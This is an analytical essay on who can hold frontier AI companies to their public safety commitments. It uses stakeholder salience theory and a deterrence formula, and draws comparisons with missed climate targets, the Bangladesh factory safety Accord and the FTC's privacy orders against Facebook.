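# Who can make an AI company keep its safety promises

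## Power, legitimacy and urgency, and what enforcing a promise takes

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to forbid certain uses, to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and, in Anthropic's case, to stop training if its safeguards fell short. These promises are safety commitments, which are public statements that a company will or will not do something to limit harm from its models.

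Companies have kept some of these commitments, broken others and withdrawn a few. Most are not contracts with anyone outside the company. So once a promise becomes expensive to keep, whether the company keeps it depends largely on who can object and what they can do about it. Those who might object include directors, employees, investors, customers, governments, courts, regulators, the app stores and cloud firms that distribute models, campaigners and journalists. Management scholars call all of them stakeholders. Under R. Edward Freeman's 1984 definition, which most of the field still uses, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organisation's achievement of its objectives.

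This definition is too broad because it includes nearly everybody. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) proposed a way to distinguish among stakeholders based on whom managers do heed, rather than whom they ought to heed. It defined salience as the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claim, and traced it to three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. By March 2019, Google Scholar listed more than 12,600 works citing the paper, according to *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019).

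### Three attributes, seven classes

A stakeholder has power over a company if it can get the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. Mitchell and colleagues classify power by the means used to exercise it, following the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Coercive power rests on force or restraint, and Etzioni's examples are a gun, a whip and a lock. Utilitarian power rests on granting or withholding money, goods and services. Normative power rests on symbols such as prestige and esteem.

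Law is hard to place in this scheme. Mitchell and colleagues classed wrongful-dismissal suits by former employees as utilitarian power, presumably because such suits are about money, whereas Khurram and colleagues list litigation with force and threats as coercive. The second classification fits AI companies better, because a court order or a national ban restrains a company whether or not any money changes hands. Coercive power here therefore includes the power of law. A regulator that can order a chatbot off the market has coercive power, a cloud firm that can refuse to rent computers to the company has utilitarian power, and a well-known researcher whose resignation letter would embarrass the company has normative power.

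Legitimacy is the general view that a stakeholder's claim is proper under accepted rules and values. A stakeholder can have either legitimacy or power without the other, though people often assume the two go together. Mitchell and colleagues gave an example of each case. Minority shareholders in a closely held company have a legitimate claim but no means of pressing it. A corporate raider has the means, but the managers he threatens do not accept his use of them as legitimate. Max Weber called the combination of power and legitimacy "authority".

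According to Khurram and colleagues, Eesley and Lenox argued in 2006 that the legitimacy of a claim is distinct from the legitimacy of the claimant, and that each has its own effects. The distinction matters for safety commitments because a company's rivals are often the first to point out that it has broken one, and their complaint may be sound even if they have an obvious motive for making it.

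A claim is urgent only if it has both time pressure and importance. Time pressure is the degree to which the stakeholder finds delay unacceptable. Importance means that the claim matters greatly to the stakeholder, for instance because they have something at risk or hold assets that would be worth little elsewhere. A promise to test a model before release creates time pressure, because an objection is much less useful a week after release than a week before. Urgency does not measure danger. Mitchell and colleagues imagined people living near a nuclear plant that is about to melt down, who have a very serious claim but may not know it and so do not press it.

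The three attributes combine into seven classes. The names come from the 1997 paper; the AI examples are illustrations.

| Class | Attributes | Expected salience | An example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | A celebrity with tens of millions of followers who has never taken an interest in AI |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A university laboratory that uses a model free of charge for its research |
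| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone protester outside the office who wants all training to stop this week |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | A state's attorney general (its chief law officer), who supervises the charity that controls the company, while no dispute is open |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | People whose photographs strangers have turned into sexual images with a chatbot |
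| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate | A thief who has copied a model's weights and threatens to publish them tonight |
| Definitive | All three | High | OpenAI's board on the day in November 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive |

The central proposition is that salience rises with the number of attributes that managers perceive. Managers do not consider someone with none of these attributes a stakeholder.

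The original example of a demanding stakeholder is a picketer outside a chemical company with a sign saying that the world is ending and the company is the cause. Mitchell and colleagues expected the managers to find him irritating and do nothing. Protesters have since taken much the same message to AI companies. Whether they are also just demanding stakeholders depends on how widely other people share their fear, because legitimacy depends on what people generally think, which can change.

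For safety commitments, the dependent class deserves the most attention. The 1997 paper's example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Local residents had an urgent and legitimate claim against Exxon but almost no power to press it. They made progress once the state government and the courts took up the claim. Most people whom an AI safety commitment protects are in a similar position, because they are members of the public who have never dealt with the company and have no power of their own to influence it.

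### Attributes that managers perceive, and that stakeholders gain and lose

Mitchell and colleagues argued that a stakeholder's power, legitimacy and urgency vary over time and are matters of perception, and that stakeholders may be unaware they have an attribute or may choose not to use it. Managers are central to the theory because their perceptions determine which stakeholders they listen to.

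Managers can misjudge how much power, legitimacy or urgency a stakeholder has. In 1993 shareholders of IBM, General Motors, Kodak, Westinghouse and American Express became active after the value of their holdings fell. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the top managers failed to respond properly to these shareholders, who by then had all three attributes, and lost their jobs. Khurram and colleagues note that managers can also credit a stakeholder with more than it has, and that researchers have hardly studied either mistake. An AI company's executives may well underestimate a legal right that its holder has never exercised. Although the right is legally as strong as ever, they may give it little weight in their planning until someone invokes it.

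Stakeholders can also acquire whichever of power, legitimacy or urgency they lack, usually from each other. The longest example in the 1997 paper is the African National Congress, seen from the position of multinational companies in South Africa. It started with an urgent claim but no power and, in the eyes of the ruling order, no legitimacy. It then took up force, which made it dangerous but did not win it high salience. When it gave up force and gained legitimacy abroad, it became a dependent stakeholder, and investors in the multinationals lent it their power. Khurram and colleagues cite a smaller, similar case from Jeurissen (2004). Dutch financial institutions had power and legitimacy with regard to IHC-Caland, a company with operations in Burma, but did not press it until campaign groups pressed them. The campaigners supplied the missing urgency, and neither group would have had much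 influence alone.

### How the theory has fared in tests

Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999), in *Who matters to CEOs?*, ran the first large test, with data from the chief executives of 80 large American firms. They found strong support for a link between the three attributes and salience, but no link between salience and the firms' financial performance. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the chief executives themselves supplied the data. An executive who says that customers are powerful, legitimate and urgent will probably also say that customers are a priority, and the two answers may not reflect separate facts about the firm. Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the survey with managers of small businesses, and their results partly matched the earlier ones.

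Case studies show more directly what managers do. In *A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers*, Parent and Deephouse (2007) compared the organising committees of two sporting events, the 2001 Games of La Francophonie and the 1999 Pan American Games, and interviewed managers at three levels of the hierarchy. They too found that stakeholders with more of the attributes were more salient to managers. Power had the largest effect, then urgency, then legitimacy. Managers' level and role also affected which stakeholders they noticed and how much priority they gave each one.

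Most of the stakeholders that the managers described were definitive, dominant or dormant, the three classes that have power in common. The other types were rare. Two sporting committees are thin evidence for how AI companies behave, but if the pattern carries over, executives will mostly overlook the public's claim altogether, rather than give it a low priority, unless someone with power brings it in.

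Khurram and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2017. They searched databases covering more than a thousand journals, found over 700 articles, and kept the 57 that seriously applied or developed the theory. Thirteen of these tested the central proposition at a single point in time, and the reviewers judged that they support it. Another fourteen looked at how stakeholders' positions change, but the reviewers knew of only one study that examined the changing relationship statistically, and two of the three reviewers had written it. The claim that stakeholders gain and lose attributes is therefore plausible and well illustrated, but poorly measured.

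Scholars also dispute which attributes belong in the theory. Khurram and colleagues report that Neville, Bell and Whitwell objected in 2011 to using urgency to identify stakeholders, because pressing a claim hard does not give a person a stake. On their view, power and legitimacy settle who counts, and urgency only makes the theory dynamic. They also wanted to narrow legitimacy to the moral kind, because a stakeholder who seems legitimate merely for benefiting the company already counts as having utilitarian power, and the theory would count the same thing twice. And they objected to treating each attribute as present or absent when attributes come in degrees, which Mitchell and colleagues had conceded in 1997. Eesley and Lenox argued that a claim can be urgent, but that a stakeholder's own urgency is just its willingness to use its power and so belongs under power. Khurram and colleagues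 disagree mildly with both groups and would keep the urgency of the claim and of the claimant.

Neville and his co-authors seem to be right about who can enforce a promise, and the 1997 paper about when they will. An attorney general has the same legal authority over a charity with or without open complaints. Complaints affect whether the attorney general uses that authority and whether the company expects it to be used.

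Some writers would add attributes rather than remove them. Khurram and colleagues count four proposed additions: proximity, frequency of contact, status, and organisation, meaning that people have formed a body that can speak for them. The last is clearly relevant to AI, whose hundreds of millions of users mostly have no such body. Others suspect that the attributes carry different weight in different companies. *Ethical Theory and Stakeholder-Related Decisions* (Jones, Felps and Bigley, 2007) describes five corporate cultures, from self-interested to altruistic, and suggests that power counts for more at the selfish end and moral legitimacy at the altruistic end. If so, AI companies that profess a public mission ought to respond to legitimate claimants without being forced. The evidence on managers' values is mixed, however. According to Khurram and colleagues, the survey of 80 chief executives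 found that the executives' values made no difference to the link between attributes and salience. Gifford concluded in 2010, from several cases of shareholder engagement, that managers' values mattered a good deal. In 2018 the theory's three originators returned to it with a colleague in *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues), which still called it a "continuing challenge" to explain how managers identify stakeholders.

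### What a crisis changes

A crisis is an event that threatens a company's standing or survival and forces decisions within days or weeks. Alpaslan, Green and Mitroff (2009) applied the three attributes to such events in *Corporate Governance in the Context of Crises*. They observed that a crisis meets both conditions for urgency, since time is short and the stakes are high. They also described three ways a crisis can change a stakeholder's position. Dormant stakeholders may become dangerous, for example by launching a hostile takeover or stirring up the news media. Discretionary stakeholders become dependent when the crisis harms them, as happened to the residents of Prince William Sound. Dominant stakeholders become definitive, as in a bankruptcy, when courts place the claims of creditors who had only been collecting interest ahead of the shareholders' claims.

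In each of the three shifts, the crisis adds only urgency. An accident does not give its victims power. The stakeholders who end up with all three attributes already had power and legitimacy, and everyone else has to influence the company through them. If this is right, the useful thing to know about an AI company before a crisis is who has authority over it, because a crisis will mostly prompt those who have it to use it and will create little new authority.

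Alpaslan and colleagues illustrated their argument with examples but did not test it. They contrasted Johnson & Johnson, which recalled Tylenol in 1982 after several deaths and soon recovered its market share, with Firestone, which knew its tyres were faulty long before it was forced to recall them in 2000. They chose both cases already knowing the outcomes. They also cited a comparison of 82 Israeli businesses and non-profit organisations in which those that focused strictly on profit were more prone to crisis, but this association may have other causes.

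*StakeS-holder Management and Crisis Resilience* (Acquier, Gand and Szpirglas, 2006) draws on a six-month study, with 20 interviews, of a public transport company after the works for its new metro line collapsed beneath a school, which was empty by luck. The contract made the builder fully responsible, so the company could have relied on its legal position and treated the collapse as an engineering problem. Its crisis communication expert saw that pupils' parents, teachers, the town's school administration, the police and the press now mattered to the project, though none of them had the day before. She argued that the company should act as though it were responsible, since a bare denial might put the whole metro line at risk. Staff in the technical department thought this unfair and humiliating, but she prevailed, partly because the company remained free to sue the builder.

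Acquier and colleagues approached the case with two criticisms of the usual stakeholder analysis, both drawn from existing literature. The first is that it treats stakeholders' interests and salience as fixed, although they can change. The second is that it treats the company as a single actor, although earlier research had found that crises stir up internal conflict and threaten a company's unity. The second criticism applies directly to AI companies, whose staff and directors have at times been among the strongest claimants against management.

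A crisis does not become urgent for everyone at the same time. In *Who are the Stakeholders Now?*, Magness (2008) examined two environmental accidents in the mining industry. She measured managers' reactions by changes in company disclosures, and shareholders' reactions by the shares' returns and risk. Managers reacted only to the first accident, and shareholders only to the second. This fits the claim that salience depends on the perceptions of whoever is deciding, but the pattern would be hard to predict from the accidents alone. It is even less clear how long the effect lasts. Alpaslan and colleagues diagrammed the situation before and after a crisis, but not in the following year. Research on crises in general does not settle the question. The review *Crises and Crisis Management* (2017) describes a field with "little consensus and integration" and some contradictory advice.

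### From attention to enforcement

Even a perfect theory of salience would only explain whose claims managers put first, not whether the company then does what it promised. Managers can give a claim their full attention in order to defeat it. In what the crisis literature calls the defensive posture, a company admits some responsibility but still fights. Managers can also respond without doing much. According to the summary by Khurram and colleagues, Mattingly (2007) found that firms cooperate with stakeholders who have power and legitimacy but communicate with those who have urgency. A campaign can therefore achieve salience, and get a meeting and a thoughtful blog post, without making the company any more likely to keep its promise.

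Enforcing a promise requires more, and it takes four steps. First, somebody has to learn of the breach. Second, that person, or someone they can reach, needs standing, meaning a right to act on the breach. Third, the action has to leave the company worse off. Finally, the company has to correct the breach by doing what it promised or undoing what it did.

The first step is easy to overlook because none of the three attributes corresponds to it. Power roughly matches the ability to impose a penalty, legitimacy roughly matches standing, and urgency helps explain why a stakeholder acts in time. But a stakeholder can have both power and legitimacy and still not know that something is wrong. Alpaslan and colleagues recall the DC-10 airliner. Convair, a contractor, warned McDonnell Douglas that the cargo doors were unsafe. McDonnell Douglas ignored the warning and used its contract with Convair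 to keep the information from the Federal Aviation Administration, the one body that could have refused to certify the aircraft. Soon after certification, a DC-10 crashed because of a cargo door. This problem is especially likely with AI safety commitments, since many of them concern things that happen inside the company, such as which tests it ran on a model and what it did about the results.

Standing includes more than the right to sue. Directors can vote, customers can cancel, and app stores can apply their own rules to the apps they carry. But many people who want to enforce a safety commitment have no standing of any kind, and can only try to interest someone who has it.

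A penalty also doesn't guarantee a correction, because a company can pay a fine and carry on with the breach. Some breaches can't be corrected at all. If a company publishes a model's weights without running the tests it had promised, other people will have copies within hours, and no order to the company will retrieve those copies.

A single stakeholder seldom completes all four steps. More often, an employee learns of the breach, a journalist makes it public, and an official with standing takes the company to a court that can penalize it.

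### When a penalty deters

It is better if the company never breaks the promise in the first place. The simplest condition for that comes from the economics of crime. A penalty deters a breach only if its probability times its size is greater than what the company gains from the breach:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability that the company incurs the penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is the gain. The penalty can be a fine, or it can be lost contracts or engineers leaving, as long as one is willing to put a figure on those losses.

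Suppose a company has promised four weeks of outside testing before each release. (Every number in this example is invented.) Skipping the testing would earn it an extra $40 million, which is *G*. The penalty, if it ends up paying, is $180 million. The probability that it pays, *p*, depends on the earlier steps of enforcement. If there is a 50% chance that anyone outside learns of the breach, an 80% chance that somebody with standing then acts, and a 50% chance that the action succeeds, *p* is 20% and the expected penalty is $36 million. That is less than $40 million, so a company that cares only about money skips the tests, even though the penalty is more than four times the gain.

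If a reporting rule makes it certain that outsiders learn of the breach, *p* doubles to 40%, the expected penalty rises to $72 million, and the company runs the tests, even though the penalty itself hasn't changed. A correction can also deter. If a company that loses the case must also give up the $40 million it gained, it stands to lose $220 million. With *p* still at 20%, the expected loss is $44 million, which is again enough to deter it.

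Suppose instead that the law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, as California's law on frontier models does. Even if punishment were certain, the fine for a single violation would be at most a fortieth of the gain, so the fine alone would not deter the company. The law might still work in other ways, such as by exposing breaches that customers and investors could then punish.

The condition assumes that managers weigh a small chance of a large loss at its average value, but some people fear a large loss more than that and others less. It also ignores delay, though a penalty that arrives after four years of litigation deters less than one due next month. The *p* that governs behaviour is the managers' own estimate, so perception matters here as it does in the theory of salience. Managers may assume that a regulator that has never brought a case never will. Finally, many people keep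 promises because they made them, and the condition describes what holds a company to its promises when that motive is missing or outweighed.

### Four forms of commitment

The result of such a calculation depends heavily on the promise's legal form. The promise of four weeks' testing could take any of the four main forms.

The company might write the promise into its own policy. Most AI companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, began this way. Outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the text, and may have some recourse if the text misled customers or investors. Otherwise, a breach mostly just embarrasses the company. The company can also avoid a breach by deleting the four weeks from the policy a month before release, since it would then have changed the promise rather than broken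 it. Critics would have to object to the change itself, which is harder to be indignant about than a broken promise.

A company might instead make the promise to a government, as several did at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The promise may be no more binding, but a government has coercive power over the company in other matters, buys its products and can propose new laws, so managers have reason to keep the government content. This works only while the government cares about the promise. Later officials may consider it a nuisance or want the company to move faster.

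A contract or a formal legal undertaking gives the other party a right it can enforce in court. If the company has agreed with a customer or an attorney general to do four weeks of testing, it cannot withdraw from the agreement alone. But usually no one else can enforce the agreement, including the members of the public whom the testing would have protected. The party that can enforce it may prefer to waive its right, perhaps in return for something it wants more. A powerful customer may even use its position to get safety limits removed.

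The last form is a policy that a statute makes binding. The statute requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company violates its own policy, it also violates the law, and a public official gains standing that nobody had under the policy alone. But the company still writes the framework. Unless the statute sets a minimum, the company can shorten the four weeks to one, publish the new version, and comply with that.

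## Three promises from other industries: climate targets, factory safety and privacy

AI companies have been making safety commitments for only a few years, too short a time to show how such commitments usually turn out. Other industries have older promises, which differ in who could enforce them. Companies that set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020 were not accountable to anyone in particular for meeting them. Clothing brands that promised safer factories in Bangladesh signed a contract with trade unions. Facebook promised its users privacy, and a US regulator turned that promise into a legal order backed by penalties.

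### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set an emissions target for 2020. They took the targets from CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data from companies, and kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

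Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the outcome. For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 came, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target, and the airline had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

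Some companies that dropped a target replaced it with a more ambitious one, so a dropped target doesn't always hide a failure. But Jiang and colleagues were able to check the dropped targets that called for an absolute cut in emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed them. If the same share holds for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 200 of them were going to miss, and the real failure rate was closer to 28% than to 8.5%. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020.

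The failures drew little notice outside the companies. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their climate targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. The press covered three of the 88 (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), all of which had admitted missing their targets. The researchers found no coverage of the dropped targets. Journalists seem to have reported what companies told them, and companies issued press releases only about their successes.

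The study then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, looking at share prices and trading volume around the news, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage, and rating agencies' environmental scores. It found no significant penalty for missing a target, except that one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. Yet when the companies first announced their targets, their media coverage had become more favourable and their environmental scores had risen.

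The study covered only 88 admitted failures, so it could have missed a modest penalty. Investors also can't react to failures they haven't heard about. After news articles about their misses, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse, over a period ending ten days after the article. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two companies are weak evidence, since other news also moves share prices. Still, these cases suggest that investors were partly unaware of the misses rather than indifferent to them, and that the companies that fared worst were the ones that had been honest.

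A reporting rule alone may not fix this. In countries that make environmental disclosure compulsory, a smaller share of companies met their targets, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer to drop a target when missing it would attract attention, though they also acknowledge that claims of success may be less reliable where no rule exists. Both failures and disappearances were less common in countries with a freer press. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a rule requiring companies to report on their current promises should also make them account for the ones they have dropped.

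Companies have kept making new promises despite the lack of consequences for breaking them. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of the targets are at risk. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had seen that missing a target had no consequences.

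An AI company's safety framework is a similar kind of promise, since the company writes it, reports on it and can withdraw it. It is harder to check than an emissions target, which has a number and a date. The researchers could work out from published emissions that a company would have missed a target it no longer mentioned, but nobody can do that with a promise to have "adequate" safeguards. A silent deletion is much more likely to be noticed, though, because there are only a few frontier AI companies, and journalists, researchers and rivals read their policies closely. People would then know about the dropped promise, as they did not in the climate case, but they would still have no standing to enforce it. Shareholders could file proposals about a missed emissions target, and customers could switch to another company, but nobody could require the company to cut its emissions.

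### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The workers sewed clothes for foreign brands but worked for local suppliers, so they had no contract with the brands and no practical way to enforce the codes of conduct that many brands had published. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, they were dependent stakeholders, who had a legitimate and urgent claim but no power.

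The following month, the first brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It changed the workers' position by making two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, parties to a contract with the brands. The brands agreed to have independent engineers inspect their suppliers' factories, to require repairs by set deadlines, to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused. About 200 companies joined, including H&M, Adidas, Primark and Marks & Spencer, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*.

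If a union believed a brand was not doing its part, it could complain to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives. If the committee did not settle the complaint, the union could take it to arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome both sides have agreed in advance to accept. The courts of the brand's home country could then enforce the arbitrator's decision. A union could therefore hold a brand to the agreement by showing an arbitrator that the brand had not done what it agreed to do, without having to persuade the brand that safety was important.

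The unions used it twice, beginning cases against two global brands in 2016 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *PCA Press Release*, 2018). According to IndustriALL, they argued that one brand had not required its factories to fix hazards in time. They also accused the brands of not ensuring that factories had the money for repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled in January 2018, for $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund supporting garment workers. The unions reported that the two settlements together would secure repairs at over 200 factories (LALIVE, *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh*, 2018). IndustriALL (2018) reported that both brands had met all their terms by July 2018.

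Two million dollars is not much for a global brand, and spread across 150 factories it comes to about $13,000 each. The cases did not settle until the last months of the Accord's original five-year term, and the unions relied on lawyers who worked for free. The tribunal kept the brands' names confidential, as Freshfields noted, so the brands paid but suffered little damage to their reputations. The unions did obtain a correction, since most of the money went into repairs that the brands had promised.

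The two cases were a small part of the Accord's work. In their first inspections, its engineers checked about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, such as missing fire doors, bad wiring and overloaded floors. The Accord published each factory's inspection report and repair progress, so the unions could see which repairs were late without needing a whistleblower. By the end of 2018, the factories had fixed roughly 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

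A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, declined to join and instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs. Its members had some obligations to each other, such as paying dues, but critics called it non-binding because unions were not parties to it and could not take a member to arbitration. By the end of 2018, the Alliance too reported that its factories had completed about 90% of their repairs.

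On that figure, binding arbitration made no visible difference, but the two schemes weren't independent. Many factories supplied members of both, so the Alliance's results partly reflect repairs that the Accord's brands were bound to demand. The Alliance's members also knew that campaigners would compare any shortfall with the Accord's results. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a voluntary scheme would have done alone. Probably inspection and the threat of losing orders got most of the hazards fixed, while arbitration dealt with brands that delayed.

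The Accord is also an exception to the pattern that Alpaslan and colleagues described, in which a crisis makes claims urgent but adds little new authority. The Rana Plaza disaster led to unions gaining a legal right that they had not had. Unions and labour groups had drafted a binding agreement before the collapse, though only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed it. Campaigners could then present an existing text to companies that suddenly needed to be seen acting. If they had started drafting in May 2013, many of those companies might have lost interest before there was anything to sign.

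No AI company has made a comparable contract with a body that represents the people its safety commitments protect. (The White House Accord of 2026 shares the name, but its commitments are voluntary.) Such a contract would be harder to write. Garment workers had unions to sign for them, but a dangerous model could harm the public at large, and it isn't obvious who could sign for the public. There is also no broad agreement on what makes a model safe, as there is among engineers about buildings. One feature of the garment Accord might carry over to AI, because it bound about 200 competitors at once. A brand that paid for repairs could expect its rivals to be paying too, while an AI company that delays a release for testing has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

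### How a broken privacy promise becomes a deceptive practice

Facebook's promises were closer in form to those of AI companies because it made them to the public. In 2010, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told users that the company would never sell their information to anyone (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*).

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act on such statements because its founding statute forbids deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant any harm (Chopra, 2019, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*).

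The offence is a mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does. If a company's website says it does not pass personal data to advertisers, and it does, the statement is false while users are relying on it. A promise about the future is harder to challenge. If a company makes a sincere promise and announces two years later that it has changed its mind, the promise was not a false statement when the company made it. A promise is a false statement if the company never intended to keep it, or continues to display it after abandoning it. The case is also stronger if people have already handed something over because of the promise, as Facebook's users had with their data.

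The campaign group EPIC complained to the FTC about Facebook in December 2009 and January 2010 (EPIC, *FTC Facebook Settlement*). In 2011 the FTC charged the company on eight counts. According to Chopra, Facebook had made public friends lists that users might have set to private, shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to, and left photos accessible after users quit.

The parties settled, and the order became final in August 2012 with no monetary penalty. According to Orrick's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook* (2012), the order barred Facebook from making deceptive privacy claims. It also required the company to get users' consent before changing how it shared their data, and to submit to outside assessments for twenty years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties for violating an order, so the main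 thing it gained in 2012 was the power to punish Facebook if it violated this one. By 2019 those penalties had reached $42,530 per violation.

### The $5 billion penalty and its critics

The FTC (2019) alleged that within four months of the order, Facebook removed from its main privacy page a notice that apps used by a person's friends could collect that person's data. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this collection, but it privately let existing developers continue for another year, and some were still collecting the data in 2018.

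The order had provided for an outside assessor to catch this sort of thing, and Facebook paid PricewaterhouseCoopers to do that job throughout the period. The public found out in March 2018, when a whistleblower and the press revealed that a personality quiz had harvested data from up to 87 million profiles for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC opened its investigation only after that.

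In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook, by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere until then. The settlement required a new privacy committee on the company's board, privacy reviews of every new product, and regular compliance certifications that Mark Zuckerberg had to sign personally. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two. Benton Institute's *FTC Chairman Simons* summarises the chairman's defence that the penalty was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, and that the alternative was years of litigation for "far less" relief.

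Chopra, one of the two dissenters, replied that a penalty's size is meaningless unless compared with what the company gained, and that the majority had cited no estimate of Facebook's gains. He thought they were probably well above $5 billion, since the violations had helped Facebook grow when it most needed app developers. He compared the case with the FTC's 2012 action against Google for violating an order, in which the agency estimated Google's gain at no more than $4 million and obtained a $22.5 million penalty.

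That ratio matters because it determines how likely a penalty must be to deter a company. A company that expects to gain $4 million and risks a $22.5 million penalty will be deterred if it thinks the chance of paying is above about 18%. At that chance, a $5 billion penalty deters only a company that expects to gain less than about $900 million, which is under 2% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Chopra's estimate of the gains was a judgement rather than a calculation, but the settlement looks small even if he was wrong by a factor of five.

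Chopra also objected that the order let Facebook decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented its reasons. He compared this to asking carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of requiring them to install any. The settlement also released Facebook's officers and directors from claims that they had violated the 2012 order, although the majority cited no sworn testimony from any of them. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, said the investigation did not justify this release. In *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), Chopra recalled that the company's share price rose on news of the deal.

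### Who else had standing

Shareholders tried to hold Zuckerberg and other directors personally responsible by suing them on the company's behalf. They argued that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations and had agreed to the $5 billion to shield Zuckerberg. No earlier case accusing directors of failed oversight under Delaware law had reached trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The case settled after one day of testimony in July 2025, before Zuckerberg had to appear. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion and settled for $190 million, which insurers are paying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The money goes to the company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). Users whose data leaked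 get none of it, though Facebook had separately settled with users for $725 million.

The most damaging case against Facebook came from New Mexico, a state with about two million people. Its attorney general sued in 2021 under the state's law against deceptive practices. In September 2026 a jury found that Facebook had deceived users about how it protected their data and about its investigations of app developers. The jury rejected a claim about the removal of harmful content (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). It counted 43,899,720 violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalties come to $219.5 billion.

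The judge found that the conduct justified the maximum rate but cut the total to $25 billion, plus 15% annual interest until Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, pays. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Meta expects to win on appeal. If the award survives, one small state will have obtained five times what the federal government did, over much of the same conduct. That supports Chopra's view that Facebook's exposure was far greater than $5 billion. But the FTC's chairman was right about the delay. The verdict came five years after the state sued and eight years after the scandal broke. A manager deciding in 2014 whether to cut off a profitable developer probably gave little thought to what a jury might decide in 2026.

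The FTC has struggled to tighten its order against Meta. In 2023 it alleged that Meta had never set up an effective privacy programme, as the D.C. Circuit (2024) recounts. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the agency proposed to bar Meta from using minors' data to target advertising, and from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that the programme had no weaknesses. Meta sued to block the change. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the agency or a federal court controls the settlement.

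A court order does have an advantage over an informal pledge when the enforcer loses interest, because officials may have to persuade a judge to cancel the order. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a deal between the FTC and TikTok that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

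Deception law also applies to AI companies, and California has already used a similar doctrine against OpenAI. It works best when a company tells customers something false about the product they are using, such as how a chatbot treats children or what happens to their conversations. It is harder to apply when the promise protects people who aren't customers. A company that falsely claims to guard its model's weights against foreign spies has misled the public, but a court would still ask whether the claim was likely to affect anyone's decision to subscribe. That might be easier to show for a business customer who chose the company for its safety record than for a student who wanted help with an essay.

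The doctrine also gives companies a reason to promise less. The FTC pursued Facebook for specific untrue statements, and a company that had said nothing about its data sharing would have been much harder to pursue. An AI company's lawyers can therefore replace "we will test every model before release" with "we aim to test our models as appropriate".

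## OpenAI, November 2023: a board with the legal power to remove the chief executive

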